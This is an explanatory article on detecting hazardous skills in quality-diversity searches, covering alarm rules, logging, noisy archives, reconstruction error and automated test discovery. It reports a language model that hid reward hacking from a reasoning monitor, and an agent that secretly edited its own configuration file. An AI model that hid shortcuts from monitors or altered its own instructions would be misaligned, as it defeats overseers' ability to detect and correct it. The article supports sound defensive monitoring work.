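A team can use a hazard axis to steer the search in a sealed simulation if it wants to produce hazardous skills on purpose, for example to get known cases for checking other axes. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly uses QD to find varied faults in trained agents. The team's archive will then contain capable hazardous controllers, so the team has to restrict who can copy it and keep it away from real robot arms. If the skills are evolved programs, the team also has to evaluate them inside the sandbox, because a program that deletes files does so when it runs.

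When the hazard axis steers the search, a full top bin shows that the skill is possible but not how often an ordinary run would find it, because steering directs the search toward that bin.

Only recording the hazard axis leaves the search unchanged, so the counts describe what the run would have produced anyway. But recording doesn't stop the hazard, so a hazardous swing that becomes an elite keeps producing offspring until someone responds to the alarm.

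**Rejection** discards every flagged solution before it enters the archive. In the earlier example, that would remove 180 hazardous controllers and 220 harmless ones, along with any descendants they might have had. Some positions may be easy to reach only by mutating a movement that passes near the person, so their cells could stay empty.

The algorithm can give each solution a safety cost separate from its fitness. *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (Gravina, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) describes constrained MAP-Elites, which researchers have used to generate game levels. Each cell holds a feasible population, whose members compete on fitness, and an infeasible population, whose members compete to get closer to feasibility. If hazardous solutions count as infeasible, they would never replace safe ones, but safe solutions could still descend from them. However, the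 algorithm has to spend some of its evaluations on the infeasible population.

**Reduced breeding.** The designer can keep the speed axis in the grid but make flagged cells less likely to supply parents. If each top-bin cell has weight w and every other cell has weight 1, the share of parents from the top bin is

400w / (1,600 + 400w)

A weight of one sixth brings this down from 20 percent to 4 percent. Mouret and Clune tried other biases in preliminary experiments, such as favoring cells next to empty ones, and none did better than giving every cell an equal chance. They did not test a bias against particular cells, so its effect on coverage is unknown. Even with this weight, the archive would still store the best hazardous solution it found for each position, and offspring from the next bin down could land in the top bin.

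The entries in this table follow from how the methods work, since no one appears to have compared them for hazard monitoring.

| Use of the axis | Effect on coverage | Value as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Search axis, sealed simulation | Fills hazardous cells at the expense of others | Shows what is possible but not how common it would be |
| Recorded axis | None | Describes the ordinary run |
| Rejection | Loses flagged solutions and their descendants | Weakens as undetected hazards take over |
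| Separate safety cost | Keeps some flagged solutions as ancestors | Weakens in the same way, probably more slowly |
| Reduced breeding | Slows progress in and around flagged cells | Keeps flagged elites, but their number depends on the weight |

An axis that only records is the best default for an early-warning monitor, because the results stay easy to interpret. A team that also needs examples of the hazard can get them from a separate, sealed run. Rejection, safety penalties and reduced breeding are mainly ways to prevent hazards, and a team that uses them still needs a separate way to check whether they work.

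### The selective discovery proposal

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed studying prevention directly, which they called selective discovery. They asked how a search could find desirable solutions without ever evaluating a catastrophic one, such as a controller that damages the robot running it, and how much effort this would take at a given level of confidence.

Their benchmark builds on the Innovation Engine, a 2015 project in which Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune used MAP-Elites to evolve images. In this kind of setup, as Gravina and colleagues describe it, a neural network trained on real-world images distinguishes 1,000 classes. Each class is a cell, and an image's fitness in that cell is the network's confidence that the image belongs to the class.

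In the proposed benchmark, the researcher gives the algorithm two lists of cells, one desirable and one undesirable. The algorithm has to reach a high confidence threshold in the desirable cells without ever discovering a high-scoring image for an undesirable one. It does this by choosing which elites to favor as parents.

Suppose bicycles and hair dryers are desirable, revolvers are undesirable, and the threshold is 0.9. If the network's revolver score for one family of images rises from 0.1 to 0.4 over several generations, the algorithm could stop breeding from that family before any image reaches 0.9. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that it might also use semantic relationships between classes, for instance by treating images of holsters with caution. Goal switching makes this difficult because an image that looks a little like a revolver might be the best available ancestor for a hair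 dryer. Avoiding revolver-like images could therefore make hair dryers harder to find.

"Without ever" is also a very strict standard. If each new image had a one-in-a-million chance of being a high-scoring revolver, a run of ten million evaluations would produce about ten. For a 95 percent chance of producing none, the risk per evaluation would have to be about 5 in a billion.

They also suggested a simpler benchmark for novelty search, in which the algorithm must discover as many new behaviors as possible without evaluating one that crashes into a wall. No one appears to have published results on either benchmark. The two closest experiments, both from 2022, use a learned model to predict what an action will do before trying it.

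### Guided Safe Shooting

In *Guided Safe Shooting*, Paolo, Thomas and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to predict how a system responds to each action. Before every action, a planner runs a small MAP-Elites search inside this model. The planner evaluates 100 simple controllers over the next ten time steps, chooses the best one and carries out that controller's first action on the system itself, which was also simulated in these tests.

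Safe MAP-Elites changes two rules of MAP-Elites. Each cell keeps the controller with the lowest predicted safety cost, and reward only breaks ties. Only controllers with zero predicted cost can be parents, and if too few qualify, random new controllers make up the shortfall.

One test system, the Acrobot, is a double pendulum that earns more reward the higher it raises its tip. Heights above 3, out of a possible 4, are unsafe, so staying safe limits the reward it can earn. The other is a single pendulum that has to swing upright while avoiding a band of angles. Safe random search uses the same predictive model and also prioritizes the lowest predicted cost, but it tries random sequences of actions instead of running MAP-Elites.

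| Task | Planner | Time in unsafe states | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | Plain MAP-Elites | 25.6% | 2.12 |
| Acrobot | Safe MAP-Elites | 1.1% | 1.64 |
| Acrobot | Safe random search | 1.1% | 1.35 |
| Pendulum | Plain MAP-Elites | 3.01% | −2.53 |
| Pendulum | Safe MAP-Elites | 0.63% | −2.20 |
| Pendulum | Safe random search | 0.35% | −2.09 |

On the Acrobot, the safety rules cut unsafe time by more than 95 percent and reward by 23 percent. On the pendulum, reward rose slightly, probably because the unsafe band kept the planner away from the less rewarding side. The safety result for the pendulum is less certain because the confidence intervals for the two MAP-Elites planners overlap.

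Safe random search was about as safe as Safe MAP-Elites, so most of the improvement seems to come from putting safety cost first. MAP-Elites increased the reward on the harder task. On the Acrobot, the safe planners were less safe early in training, when the predictive model had little data. Safe MAP-Elites spent 2.45 percent of its time in unsafe states during the first 15 percent of training.

These figures count unsafe moments on the system itself. The planner could evaluate hazardous controllers inside the predictive model, so it did not meet the stricter goal of never discovering them. It also needed a correct formula for the safety cost, and Paolo and colleagues warn that an inaccurate predictive model could lead it into unsafe states.

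### Reset-free quality-diversity

*Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity* (Lim, Reichenbach and Cully, 2022) presents RF-QD, a method meant to let a six-legged robot build an archive of walking skills without a person carrying it back to the start after each trial. RF-QD first runs a QD search inside a learned predictive model to find candidate movements. It then discards those that look unsafe from the robot's current position and tries the most promising of the rest.

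To judge safety, it uses the distance from the robot's state s to the known danger zone Ω:

ε(s) = (dist(s, Ω) − β) / (greatest distance encountered − β)

Here β is an optional safety margin. The score is close to 1 at the safest point and reaches 0 at the edge of the danger zone, or at the margin if there is one. In the main test, RF-QD selected the most novel movement among those that headed roughly toward safety. If the robot still ended up outside the safe area, a recovery rule selected a known movement to bring it back.

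The test was a simulation in which the safe area was a circle with a radius of two meters. Each run had 10,000 evaluations. The comparison methods chose movements without regard to the robot's position, and the researchers reset the robot whenever it strayed more than half a meter outside the circle. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Method | Resets | Steps outside the safe area |
|---|---|---|
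| Ordinary QD | 54 | 908 |
| QD with a predictive model, no safety rule | 114 | 1,039.5 |
| RF-QD | 0 | 1 |

RF-QD's archive covered slightly more of the descriptor space than the archive of the method with a predictive model but no safety rule. In rooms with up to 15 columns as obstacles, RF-QD performed about as well as a version of that method that was reset after every collision.

Coverage did not fall in this experiment, because the danger depends on where the robot is standing. A long walk forward is unsafe near the edge of the circle but safe from the middle, so the robot can try it later. The parcel arm's pickup point and the person's spot are fixed, so a swing that is hazardous once is hazardous every time. A safety rule for the arm would have to exclude that swing permanently, which could reduce coverage.

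The safety rule also checks only the robot's predicted position at the end of a movement. It could allow a movement that hits a column on the way to a safe endpoint, just as the parcel's final position does not show the swing. Lim and colleagues assume that the danger zones are known and leave detecting them to future work.

They also found that the safety rule worked better with varied candidates. When they steered the search in the predictive model toward a single goal, such as movements whose outcomes the model could predict confidently, coverage and safety both got worse. They suspect that the specialized candidates left too few options for the rule to select from.

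### How selection weakens an alarm

Both experiments measured safety with the same definition of danger that the algorithm used to choose actions. This is reasonable if the definition captures the hazard exactly, as it does when the hazard is leaving a circle. But most hazard axes are proxies, and selecting solutions by a proxy can make the proxy less reliable.

Suppose the parcel arm's simulator logs speed only every tenth of a second, and three solutions land in column 7, row 15. The safe route takes 4.0 seconds. One swing takes 3.1 seconds and triggers the alarm. Another takes 3.2 seconds but crosses the corner of the person's spot between two log entries, so it doesn't trigger the alarm.

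If the algorithm only records the hazard axis, the 3.1-second swing becomes the elite, and most of its offspring will probably trigger the alarm too. If the algorithm rejects flagged solutions, the 3.2-second swing becomes the elite instead, and its offspring inherit a route that tends not to appear in the log. This can happen without anyone intending it, and without the controllers having any information about the alarm, because mutation produces both kinds of swing and the algorithm keeps only the unflagged kind.

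A count of alarms would then give a false impression of progress. In the earlier example, the monitor raised 400 alarms per 10,000 controllers and caught 180 of the 200 hazardous ones. After many generations of rejection, the run might still produce 200 hazardous controllers per 10,000, but with 140 of them descended from undetected swings. If the monitor missed those 140, caught the other 60 and still raised 220 false alarms, the total would fall from 400 to 280. That looks like a 30 percent improvement, although recall has dropped from 90 percent to 30 percent and the hazard is as common as before. (The later figures are invented.)

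Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a similar effect in a training run that put direct pressure on a language model's written reasoning. During training, terms related to reward hacking (earning a high score through a shortcut that the designers did not intend) became 61 percent less frequent. Meanwhile, features of the solutions that usually accompany such shortcuts became 26 percent more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

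A monitor that counted those terms would have shown a large improvement while the behavior was probably getting worse. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, the terms stayed about as frequent, which is evidence that the pressure caused the decline.

The comparison with QD has limits. Google analyzed one small run that was not part of any production model, and the run gradually adjusted a single model instead of selecting among many solutions. Written reasoning is also easy to change without changing the solution, whereas the parcel arm's measured speed can fall only if the movement changes or the measurement misses something. A physical axis close to the harm should therefore stay more reliable under selection than an axis such as code length, which can change without affecting what the program does. Learned axes may be especially vulnerable, because nobody knows all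 the ways to get a low value.

Updating the maximum speed at every internal time step would close the loophole in the parcel arm's log, but not loopholes that nobody has noticed. A more general safeguard is to keep at least one hazard measurement out of selection. For example, the safety cost could use speed near the person, while the monitor records the force of any contact with a simulated dummy. If the speed readings fall but the contact forces do not, selection is probably favoring solutions that avoid the speed measurement. This works only if the two measurements fail in different ways, because two numbers computed from the same sparse log would miss the same swing. This safeguard also appears to be untested in QD.

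People can also make a recorded axis less reliable. An engineer who keeps changing the fitness function and rerunning the search until the alarms stop is selecting by the axis, even though the algorithm never uses it. This selection is much weaker than selection by the algorithm, because the engineer might try ten versions while the algorithm tries ten million solutions. It is still a good reason to inspect a sample of unflagged recordings from the first version that runs without alarms.

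## Setting alarms on noisy and incomplete archive records

A recorded behavioral descriptor gives a warning only after someone sets an alarm on its values. The archive is a poor source of those values because it discards every solution that loses the competition for its cell, whether the solution is rejected on arrival or replaced later.

Suppose 25 of the parcel arm's controllers land in one cell during a run, one of them is hazardous, and fitness has nothing to do with hazard. Someone who opens the finished archive has a 1 in 25 chance of seeing the hazardous controller, or 4 percent. A monitor that watches every change to the archive sees it if it beats everything that arrived earlier, and the chance of that is

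(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/25) / 25 = 15 percent

Fitness usually improves during a real run, so more newcomers would be stored in their cells, which would raise the 15 percent figure but leave the 4 percent unchanged. A log of every evaluation would certainly contain the hazardous controller.

*Loreley* (2026) describes a QD search over whole software repositories. After a run on the Zstandard compression library, the archive held 13 entries in 11 cells. All 167 versions on record, sorted by the final axes, occupied 13 cells. The archive therefore held 8 percent as many versions as the records did, and it was empty in two cells that the run had reached.

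### What to log

The monitor's log should record these items for every evaluation:

| Item | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The solution itself | Running it again |
| Raw descriptor values, with the encoder version if the axes are learned | Redrawing bins, and comparing values across retraining |
| Fitness | Separating skilled behavior from clumsy behavior |
| Parent | Tracing ancestors and descendants |
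| Random seed and simulator version | Repeating the same trial |
| Whether the solution entered the archive | Knowing whether it could breed |
| Full behavior record, or a sample of records | Measuring things that nobody thought of at the time |

For the parcel arm, everything except the behavior record might take 30 numbers per evaluation, or about 1.2 gigabytes for ten million evaluations. If full records take too much space, the monitor could keep them for every flagged solution, every solution that enters the archive and a random 1 percent of the rest. The team could regenerate the others from the seed, but parallel simulators do not always repeat a trial exactly, so the team should test regeneration before deleting anything.

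*Open-ended search for environments and adapted agents using MAP-Elites* (2023) describes a "reference map" that could record every explored solution, whether or not the archive kept it. The researchers used it to compare two versions of their algorithm. They also listed the environments they found, but left out any that closely resembled one already listed. A hazard log should keep near-duplicates, because one swing can hit someone while another a few centimeters away misses.

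### How one noisy evaluation misleads the archive

Each of the parcel arm's controllers has so far behaved the same way in every trial, but many simulators vary the starting conditions or add sensor noise. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) therefore treats a solution's fitness and descriptor as random draws from two distributions. MAP-Elites takes one draw of each and stores both as if they were exact.

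Even a small error can put a solution near the edge of a cell into the wrong one. If the parcel's measured position has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 centimeter on each axis, about 15 percent of solutions are assigned to the wrong ten-centimeter cell. With a standard deviation of 10 centimeters, about 86 percent are.

Selection then favors misplaced solutions. Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Extract-QD Framework*, describe a robot that walks on four legs but is recorded as walking on three because of a faulty sensor reading. It is faster than any robot that really walks on three legs, so it takes over their cell and none of them can replace it.

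The same process could hide a hazard on the parcel arm's speed axis. Suppose 100 controllers land in a cell for slow, safe movements. 98 are slow, and the best of them takes 4.0 seconds. The other two are fast swings with a faulty speed reading, and they take 3.1 seconds. One of the swings is certain to become the elite because of its shorter time, even though only 2 percent of the entries are hazardous. A slow reading on a stored elite is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same reading on a newly simulated controller.

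This gets worse as a run continues, because only an even luckier solution can replace a lucky one. Flageat and Cully compared the scores recorded in archives with scores from re-evaluation and found that MAP-Elites was the least accurate method they tested. On three of four tasks, even a version that generated random solutions instead of improving its elites recorded more accurate scores.

### How much of an archive survives re-evaluation

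Engebraaten, Moen and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms*, evolved controllers for a simulated swarm of drones that had to survey an area, maintain a radio network and locate a transmitter. They sorted the controllers into a grid of 10,000 cells, with one axis for the swarm's results on each job. Each run tried 40,000 controllers and simulated each one 1, 5 or 10 times. The researchers then simulated every stored controller another 100 times and sorted them into the grid again.

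| Simulations per controller during the search | Controllers stored | Left after re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,937 | 700 (24%) |
| 5 | 1,957 | 724 (37%) |
| 10 | 1,841 | 743 (40%) |

Fitness in this experiment was an exact function of the controller's settings, so the losses came only from noise in the descriptors. The missing controllers still worked, but presumably most of them turned out to belong in cells that already held a fitter one. Running ten times as many simulations left only 43 more controllers at the end, so the extra simulations mostly kept false entries out.

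Engebraaten and colleagues also noticed that the archive had recorded many controllers at an extreme of their own range of results. They suspect that MAP-Elites favors controllers with highly variable behavior, because these occasionally reach cells that are otherwise hard to fill. An unexpected entry in a hazardous cell may therefore come from a controller that is only sometimes hazardous.

*Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (Flageat and Cully, 2020) reports even larger errors in three tasks with added random noise and about 10,000 cells each. In ordinary MAP-Elites, fewer than 20 percent of the elites were in the correct cell. The paper's alternative, Deep-Grid, misplaced only about 20 percent. It stores up to 50 solutions per cell, and each new solution replaces one of them at random. A monitor could also use the stored solutions to roughly estimate a cell's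 hazard rate, but it would still need its own log because Deep-Grid can delete any of them at any time.

Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, calculated how many elites would land in the cell matching their average behavior if run once more. On a grid of 1,024 cells, the number for MAP-Elites was about 319 for an arm with eight joints, 20 for a two-legged walker and 13 for a simulated ant. Their repair algorithm, ARIA, raised these numbers to 653, 562 and 454, but used up to 430 million evaluations. ARIA also alters the solutions until they behave more consistently, so a monitor cannot use it to determine whether the original solutions were hazardous.

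### What repeated sampling costs

Averaging N evaluations divides the random error only by √N, so 50 evaluations reduce it about sevenfold. Repeated evaluations leave fewer for new solutions. Flageat and colleagues point out that with a budget of 1,024 evaluations per generation, MAP-Elites can test 1,024 new solutions once or 32 new solutions 32 times. Heavy sampling can also hold back the search, because it rejects fragile solutions whose descendants might have been good.

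Extract-ME uses a quarter of its evaluations to recheck elites and keeps up to eight candidates per cell in case one turns out to belong in another cell. In the main comparison of the paper that introduced it, Extract-ME matched the best existing method on every task except the ant, where it beat them all.

A hazard monitor only needs to recheck solutions that have raised an alarm. If 2,000 of 100,000 evaluations raise an alarm, running each of those solutions ten more times adds 20,000 evaluations, compared with a million for running every solution ten more times.

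The monitor should also summarize a solution's trials by the worst one, or by the share above the limit, instead of by the mean or median descriptor. Methods for noisy QD usually use the mean or median, which is sensible for building a collection but bad for finding occasional hazards. If a controller swings through the person's spot in 1 trial out of 20, its median trial is safe. Ten harmless repeats are not enough to dismiss an alarm, because ten more runs would reveal this swing with a probability of only 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. It takes 59 runs to reach 95 percent.

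### Choosing an alarm rule

Nobody appears to have compared alarm rules for hazards in a QD run, so the arguments for each rule are based on its design. All of them should use the log of evaluations instead of the archive, because the archive admits fewer solutions as it fills up.

A first-entry alarm goes off when a solution lands in a previously empty flagged cell. It gives the earliest warning, so it suits harms where a single example matters, such as a program that escapes its sandbox. However, noise easily sets it off. If errors put 1 in 1,000 harmless solutions into a flagged cell, a false first entry is more than 99 percent likely within 5,000 evaluations. The cell then no longer counts as empty, so the alarm will miss a real hazard that arrives later. The team can avoid this by marking a cell as entered only after repeated runs confirm that the solution belongs there.

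An alarm with a minimum fitness goes off only when a solution in a flagged cell also performs well, for example by delivering the parcel in under five seconds. This filters out many clumsy movements that are unlikely to stay in the archive and produce new solutions. The rule makes sense if only a competent movement can cause the harm, but an arm that flails through the space where a person is can injure them even if it drops the parcel and scores close to zero.

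A third option is to look for a sudden rise in entries. Suppose about 20 harmless solutions in every batch of 1,000 land in flagged cells. The count would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so an alarm set at 34 entries would go off by accident about once in 400 batches. A hazard that makes up 0.1 percent of solutions adds at most one entry per batch, which this rule would almost never detect. If a family of swings grew to 2 percent of solutions, the count would nearly double and soon set off the alarm.

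False alarms would probably occur more often than once in 400 batches, because sibling solutions resemble each other and tend to arrive in clusters. Retraining an encoder can also move many solutions into a flagged cell at once.

A sensible combination might be a first-entry alarm for the few most serious cells and a rise alarm for the others. Reviewers could then use fitness to choose which recordings to open first, with all of them still available.

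### Why most alarms are false when hazards are rare

Suppose a run evaluates 100,000 solutions, 100 of them hazardous. The monitor has 90 percent recall, which a team would have to measure with known hazards, and raises an alarm on 2 percent of harmless solutions. It catches 90 hazards and raises 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998 false alarms. Only 90 of its 2,088 alarms are correct, a precision of 4.3 percent.

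If the two alarms are independent, with the same rates as before, requiring both keeps 81 of the 90 detected hazards but only about 40 of the 1,998 false alarms. Precision rises to 67 percent, but nine more hazards are missed. Under the earlier formula, the second alarm is worth requiring unless a miss is more than about 218 times as bad as a false alarm.

Repeated checks are seldom fully independent. Running a controller again with the same seed may reproduce the same trial. A new seed helps with random noise but not with a flaw in the axis. For example, a fast pass just outside the person's spot will trigger the speed alarm with nearly every seed. Two axes computed from the same incomplete recording can also share an error.

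The table uses the same calculation as the earlier example of two models with correlated misses, applied here to both false alarms and catches.

| Rule | Hazards caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 90 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| Two alarms, independent | 81 | 40 | 67% |
| Two alarms, correlation 0.1 | 82 | 236 | 26% |
| Two alarms, correlation 0.5 | 86 | 1,019 | 7.7% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the two checks removes most of the benefit of the second, so the second should differ from the first in as many ways as possible. For the parcel arm, it could use a new seed and a finer time step, and measure contact force on a simulated dummy instead of speed.

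### Responding to an alarm

The response proposed here is to pause the run, re-evaluate the solution in isolation, trace its relatives and decide what to do. With 2,088 alarms per 100,000 evaluations, the team cannot pause for each one. The software could re-evaluate each flagged solution automatically and pause only for confirmed alarms in the most serious cells, leaving the others for a scheduled review.

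OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that in a large operation, a research model stops producing output 35 seconds after a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that does this. The system also stops output if it fails. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), says that 35 seconds is the maximum delay and that a cache in the authorization step causes it. The monitoring models can issue an alert or pause a job directly, depending on the risk.

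That system controls language models, but the same 35-second delay would matter in a fast QD run. At ten million evaluations an hour, the run would complete about 97,000 more in that time. In a sealed simulation, the main concern is to keep the log running until the last evaluation finishes. If the run moves a real robot arm or executes evolved programs, 35 seconds is long enough to do damage, so the equipment needs its own cutoff.

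Before running anything again, the team should save the archive, the log and the state of the random number generator. It can then re-evaluate the flagged solution in a separate simulator with no connection to the archive or real equipment. The first run should use the original seed, to check whether the recorded event can be reproduced. The team can then use new seeds to see how often the event happens, and make small changes, such as moving the person half a meter, to see whether the hazard depends on one exact setup.

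The parent entries in the log let the team find all the descendants of a flagged elite, including any that raised no alarm. If each iteration picks 200 parents from 400 filled cells, an elite has 0.5 offspring per iteration on average. One that stays in the archive for 1,000 iterations has about 500 direct offspring, and many of those may have offspring of their own. The team can also trace the elite's ancestors, which can reveal where the hazard first appeared.

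Family trees also make review manageable. At the rates in the example, two independent alarms would still flag about 12,000 solutions in a run of ten million. Reviewers could group these by common ancestor and watch a few recordings from each family, although relatives can differ in whether they are hazardous.

Before the run starts, the team should choose someone with the authority to resume it after an alarm, and the run should stay paused if that person does not respond. That person might resume the run unchanged after a false alarm, remove a family from the archive, correct the fitness function or end the run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A QD team could write a much shorter record of what raised the alarm, what the repeated runs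 showed and why it is safe to continue.

Before raising the alarm limit after a false alarm, the team should apply the new limit to the whole log to see which earlier alarms would disappear, including any that turned out to be real.

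## Looking for skills that no axis captures

A complete log and a well-chosen limit will not reveal a skill that produces ordinary values on every axis. The risk may grow as a run continues, because a longer search has more time to find behavior unlike anything its designers tested.

### Why early tests may lose their force

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make this argument about open-ended systems, which keep producing things that are new to an observer but that the observer can learn to predict. They borrow the definition from a 2024 paper by Hughes and colleagues. An observer studies everything the system has produced up to time t and forms a predictive model M_t. The loss L(M_t, A) is the observer's error in predicting a product A. Now freeze the observer at time t. The system shows novelty if, for every later time t′, there is a still later time t* with

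E[L(M_t, A_t′)] < E[L(M_t, A_t*)]

The frozen observer therefore always eventually meets something harder to predict. The second condition, learnability, is that an observer who keeps watching predicts better than the frozen one. This excludes television static, which stays unpredictable no matter how long anyone watches.

Axes chosen before the run have much the same limitation as the frozen observer, and so does a safety test that the system passed in its first week. Sheth and colleagues conclude that evaluation has to continue for as long as the system runs. They cite a report about an AI agent called OpenClaw, which scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behavior only two weeks later.

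The definition does not prove that later products are dangerous, because the novelty condition does not include harm, which is a separate function, h(A). Suppose an observer can predict the parcel's path to within 2 centimeters after 100,000 movements and is then frozen. By the millionth movement, its error is 10 centimeters because many controllers now spin the parcel on the way. The spinning is novel but harmless. A fast, straight swing through the spot where the person is could injure them, yet it might be one of the easiest movements to predict.

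Unpredictable behavior can still be measurable. An axis for speed near the person records 3 meters per second for any movement that passes there at that speed, whether or not anyone could have predicted it. This axis also misses the thrown parcel, but not because the parcel is hard to predict.

Sheth and colleagues' formula for a failed safety certification also records no failure in the worst case, when the observer wrongly rates the thrown parcel as harmless. The formula compares two risks, both estimated by the observer at time t, and counts a failure when an earlier product is below the acceptable limit and a later one is above it.

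Not every QD run meets the definition of open-endedness, which requires endless novelty. A robot arm with one pickup point and a fixed floor will probably run out of new behavior, while a search over programs might not. Sheth and colleagues describe a continuum between static and fully open-ended systems, so the argument applies to some runs much more than others. It is a good reason to keep looking for skills that the axes don't capture, but it doesn't help locate them.

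### TAXONS and reconstruction error

Skills that no axis captures may show up in what an encoder fails to preserve, which reconstruction error measures directly. *Unsupervised Learning and Exploration of Reachable Outcome Space* (Paolo, Laflaquière and colleagues, 2019) uses this error in TAXONS, a search algorithm designed to collect controllers that behave as differently as possible, regardless of fitness.

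TAXONS takes a small color picture at the end of each trial, and an autoencoder compresses the picture's 12,288 numbers to 10. Each controller then gets two scores. Its novelty is the average distance from its 10-number descriptor to the 15 nearest descriptors. Its surprise is the picture's reconstruction error, which tends to be high for pictures unlike those common in the autoencoder's training data. At each iteration, TAXONS picks one of the two scores with equal probability. Of the 100 controllers, it stores the five that score highest and replaces the five that score lowest with copies of them. Every 30 iterations, it trains the autoencoder on the latest pictures.

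The original tests used a wheeled robot in a maze, a four-legged ant robot and a Kuka arm that pushes a cube. *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms* (Paolo, 2022) added an arm that knocks a ball around a table. The first two columns of figures show how much of a 50 by 50 grid of final positions each method reached, in 20 runs per task. The comparison method is a novelty search that uses the true positions. The last two columns compare reduced versions of TAXONS with the full one.

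| Task | True positions | TAXONS | Novelty score only | Surprise score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball on a table | 84% | 78% | Similar | Similar |
| Maze | 73% | 66% | Similar | Worse |
| Ant | 56% | 42% | Worse | Better |
| Kuka arm | 64% | 39% | Similar | Worse |

Using both scores made TAXONS more reliable across tasks than using either alone, although this version was not the best on every task. Paolo also tried an encoder with fixed random weights, which did about as well as the trained one on the ball task and only slightly worse on the others.

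The ant result matters most for monitoring. Paolo and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder first learned to reproduce the ant's large body and ignored its legs. Later it learned the legs, and the novelty score rewarded new leg positions more than new places. The surprise score kept rewarding new places, because a misplaced body changes many more pixels than a misplaced leg.

A monitor based on the same error would also respond most strongly to large objects. A person's hand near the parcel arm might fill only a few pixels, so the arm could hit it without changing the error much. Paolo warns that this kind of learning concentrates on the most obvious parts of a scene and can miss small ones that matter.

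After a few rounds of training, a decoder that is too powerful can also rebuild pictures it has never seen, so new behavior no longer produces a high reconstruction error. A low error is therefore weak evidence that a behavior is familiar, especially if the monitor uses a large modern network. Paolo made the TAXONS decoder smaller than the encoder to avoid this problem.

High errors can be misleading too. Paolo discusses the "noisy TV" problem, a thought experiment in which a screen shows random images that always look new. A flickering lamp in the parcel arm's simulator could similarly set off false alarms throughout the run.

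TAXONS also uses only the final picture, which would not show the swing. Its successor in Paolo's thesis, STAX, takes five pictures at regular intervals and generally achieved higher coverage than versions that used only the last one. Five pictures are still too few to catch a brief hazard reliably. In a four-second movement, they would be about 0.8 seconds apart, so a pass lasting 0.2 seconds at a random moment would appear in a picture only about one time in four.

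Both algorithms steer toward surprising behavior, whereas an early-warning monitor would only record the error. No one appears to have tested whether the error can warn of hazards in a QD run.

### Reading the error on the parcel arm

Reconstruction error could reveal unusual movements that the axes miss. In the earlier compression example, the encoder kept the parcel's final position and dropped the arm's speed near the person, which left an average reconstruction error of 0.01. If a movement differs from the average by 0.6 on the dropped feature, its squared error is 0.6² = 0.36, or 36 times the usual level, even though both axes still show an ordinary final position. The swing at 3 meters per second has an error of about 9, roughly 900 times the usual level.

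However, the movement with an error of 0.36 is unusual but harmless, because it passes the person at about 0.6 meters per second, below the example's limit of 1 meter per second. A reviewer can infer from the error only that the encoder dropped something unusual, and still has to watch the recording to find out what it was and whether it could hurt someone.

The error also becomes less useful for detecting a hazard as the hazard becomes more common. If swings make up 5 percent of movements, the average error rises to about 0.43, and a swing's error is only 19 times the average. Once swings pass about 10 percent, a retrained encoder gives speed its own axis, and a swing's error is no longer unusual. A monitor should therefore record both the error, which works best while the hazard is rare, and the axes, which help only after it has become common. If swings were already common in the first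 training batch, their error would never stand out.

An encoder drops many features from a real recording, and adding up their errors can hide the one that matters. Suppose it drops 100 uncorrelated, normally distributed features, each with a variance of 0.01. The total squared error averages 1.0. A deviation of 0.6 on one feature raises it to about 1.35, but about 1 percent of ordinary movements reach that level by chance. A threshold set there would produce about 100,000 false alarms in a run of ten million evaluations.

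Checking each feature separately works much better. A deviation of 0.6 is six standard deviations. If ordinary movements followed a bell curve, they would deviate that far on any of the 100 features only about twice in ten million evaluations. Actual sensor data usually contain more extreme values, so false alarms would be more common than that, but probably still far less common than with the total.

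### Asking a language model to propose tests

Reconstruction error cannot reveal a hazard that the recordings do not contain. If the simulator always uses a one-kilogram parcel, someone has to think of trying five kilograms. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, automated this kind of thinking for language models. In Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), one model acts as a scientist that invents tasks for another, the subject. Each generation has five steps:

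1. Show the scientist a random sample of the tasks found so far.
2. Have it write a new family of tasks as computer code, with instructions and a scoring method.
3. Let it correct errors and adjust the difficulty to the subject.
4. Find the most similar existing tasks, and have the scientist decide whether the new one is "interestingly new".
5. If it is, run the subject on the task several times and store the task and the results.

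In the main experiment, GPT-4o played both roles. After 5,000 generations, ACD had found 1,330 new tasks, which fell into 25 clusters ranging from logic puzzles to legal texts. GPT-4o solved a riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row.

Lu and colleagues then kept GPT-4o as the subject and made Claude Sonnet 3.5 the scientist. This run produced 2,873 tasks in 46 clusters. The tasks covered many of the same areas as the first run, plus some it had missed, such as inventing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. One scientist model can therefore miss large areas that another finds, and Lu and colleagues recommend using several. The two totals can be compared only roughly, though, because each scientist also decided which of its own tasks were new, and Claude may have been more lenient.

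About 20 percent of GPT-4o's proposals were still new after 5,000 generations. If that rate held, another 5,000 generations would add about 1,000 tasks, so someone using ACD to look for hazards could not assume that a finished run had found everything.

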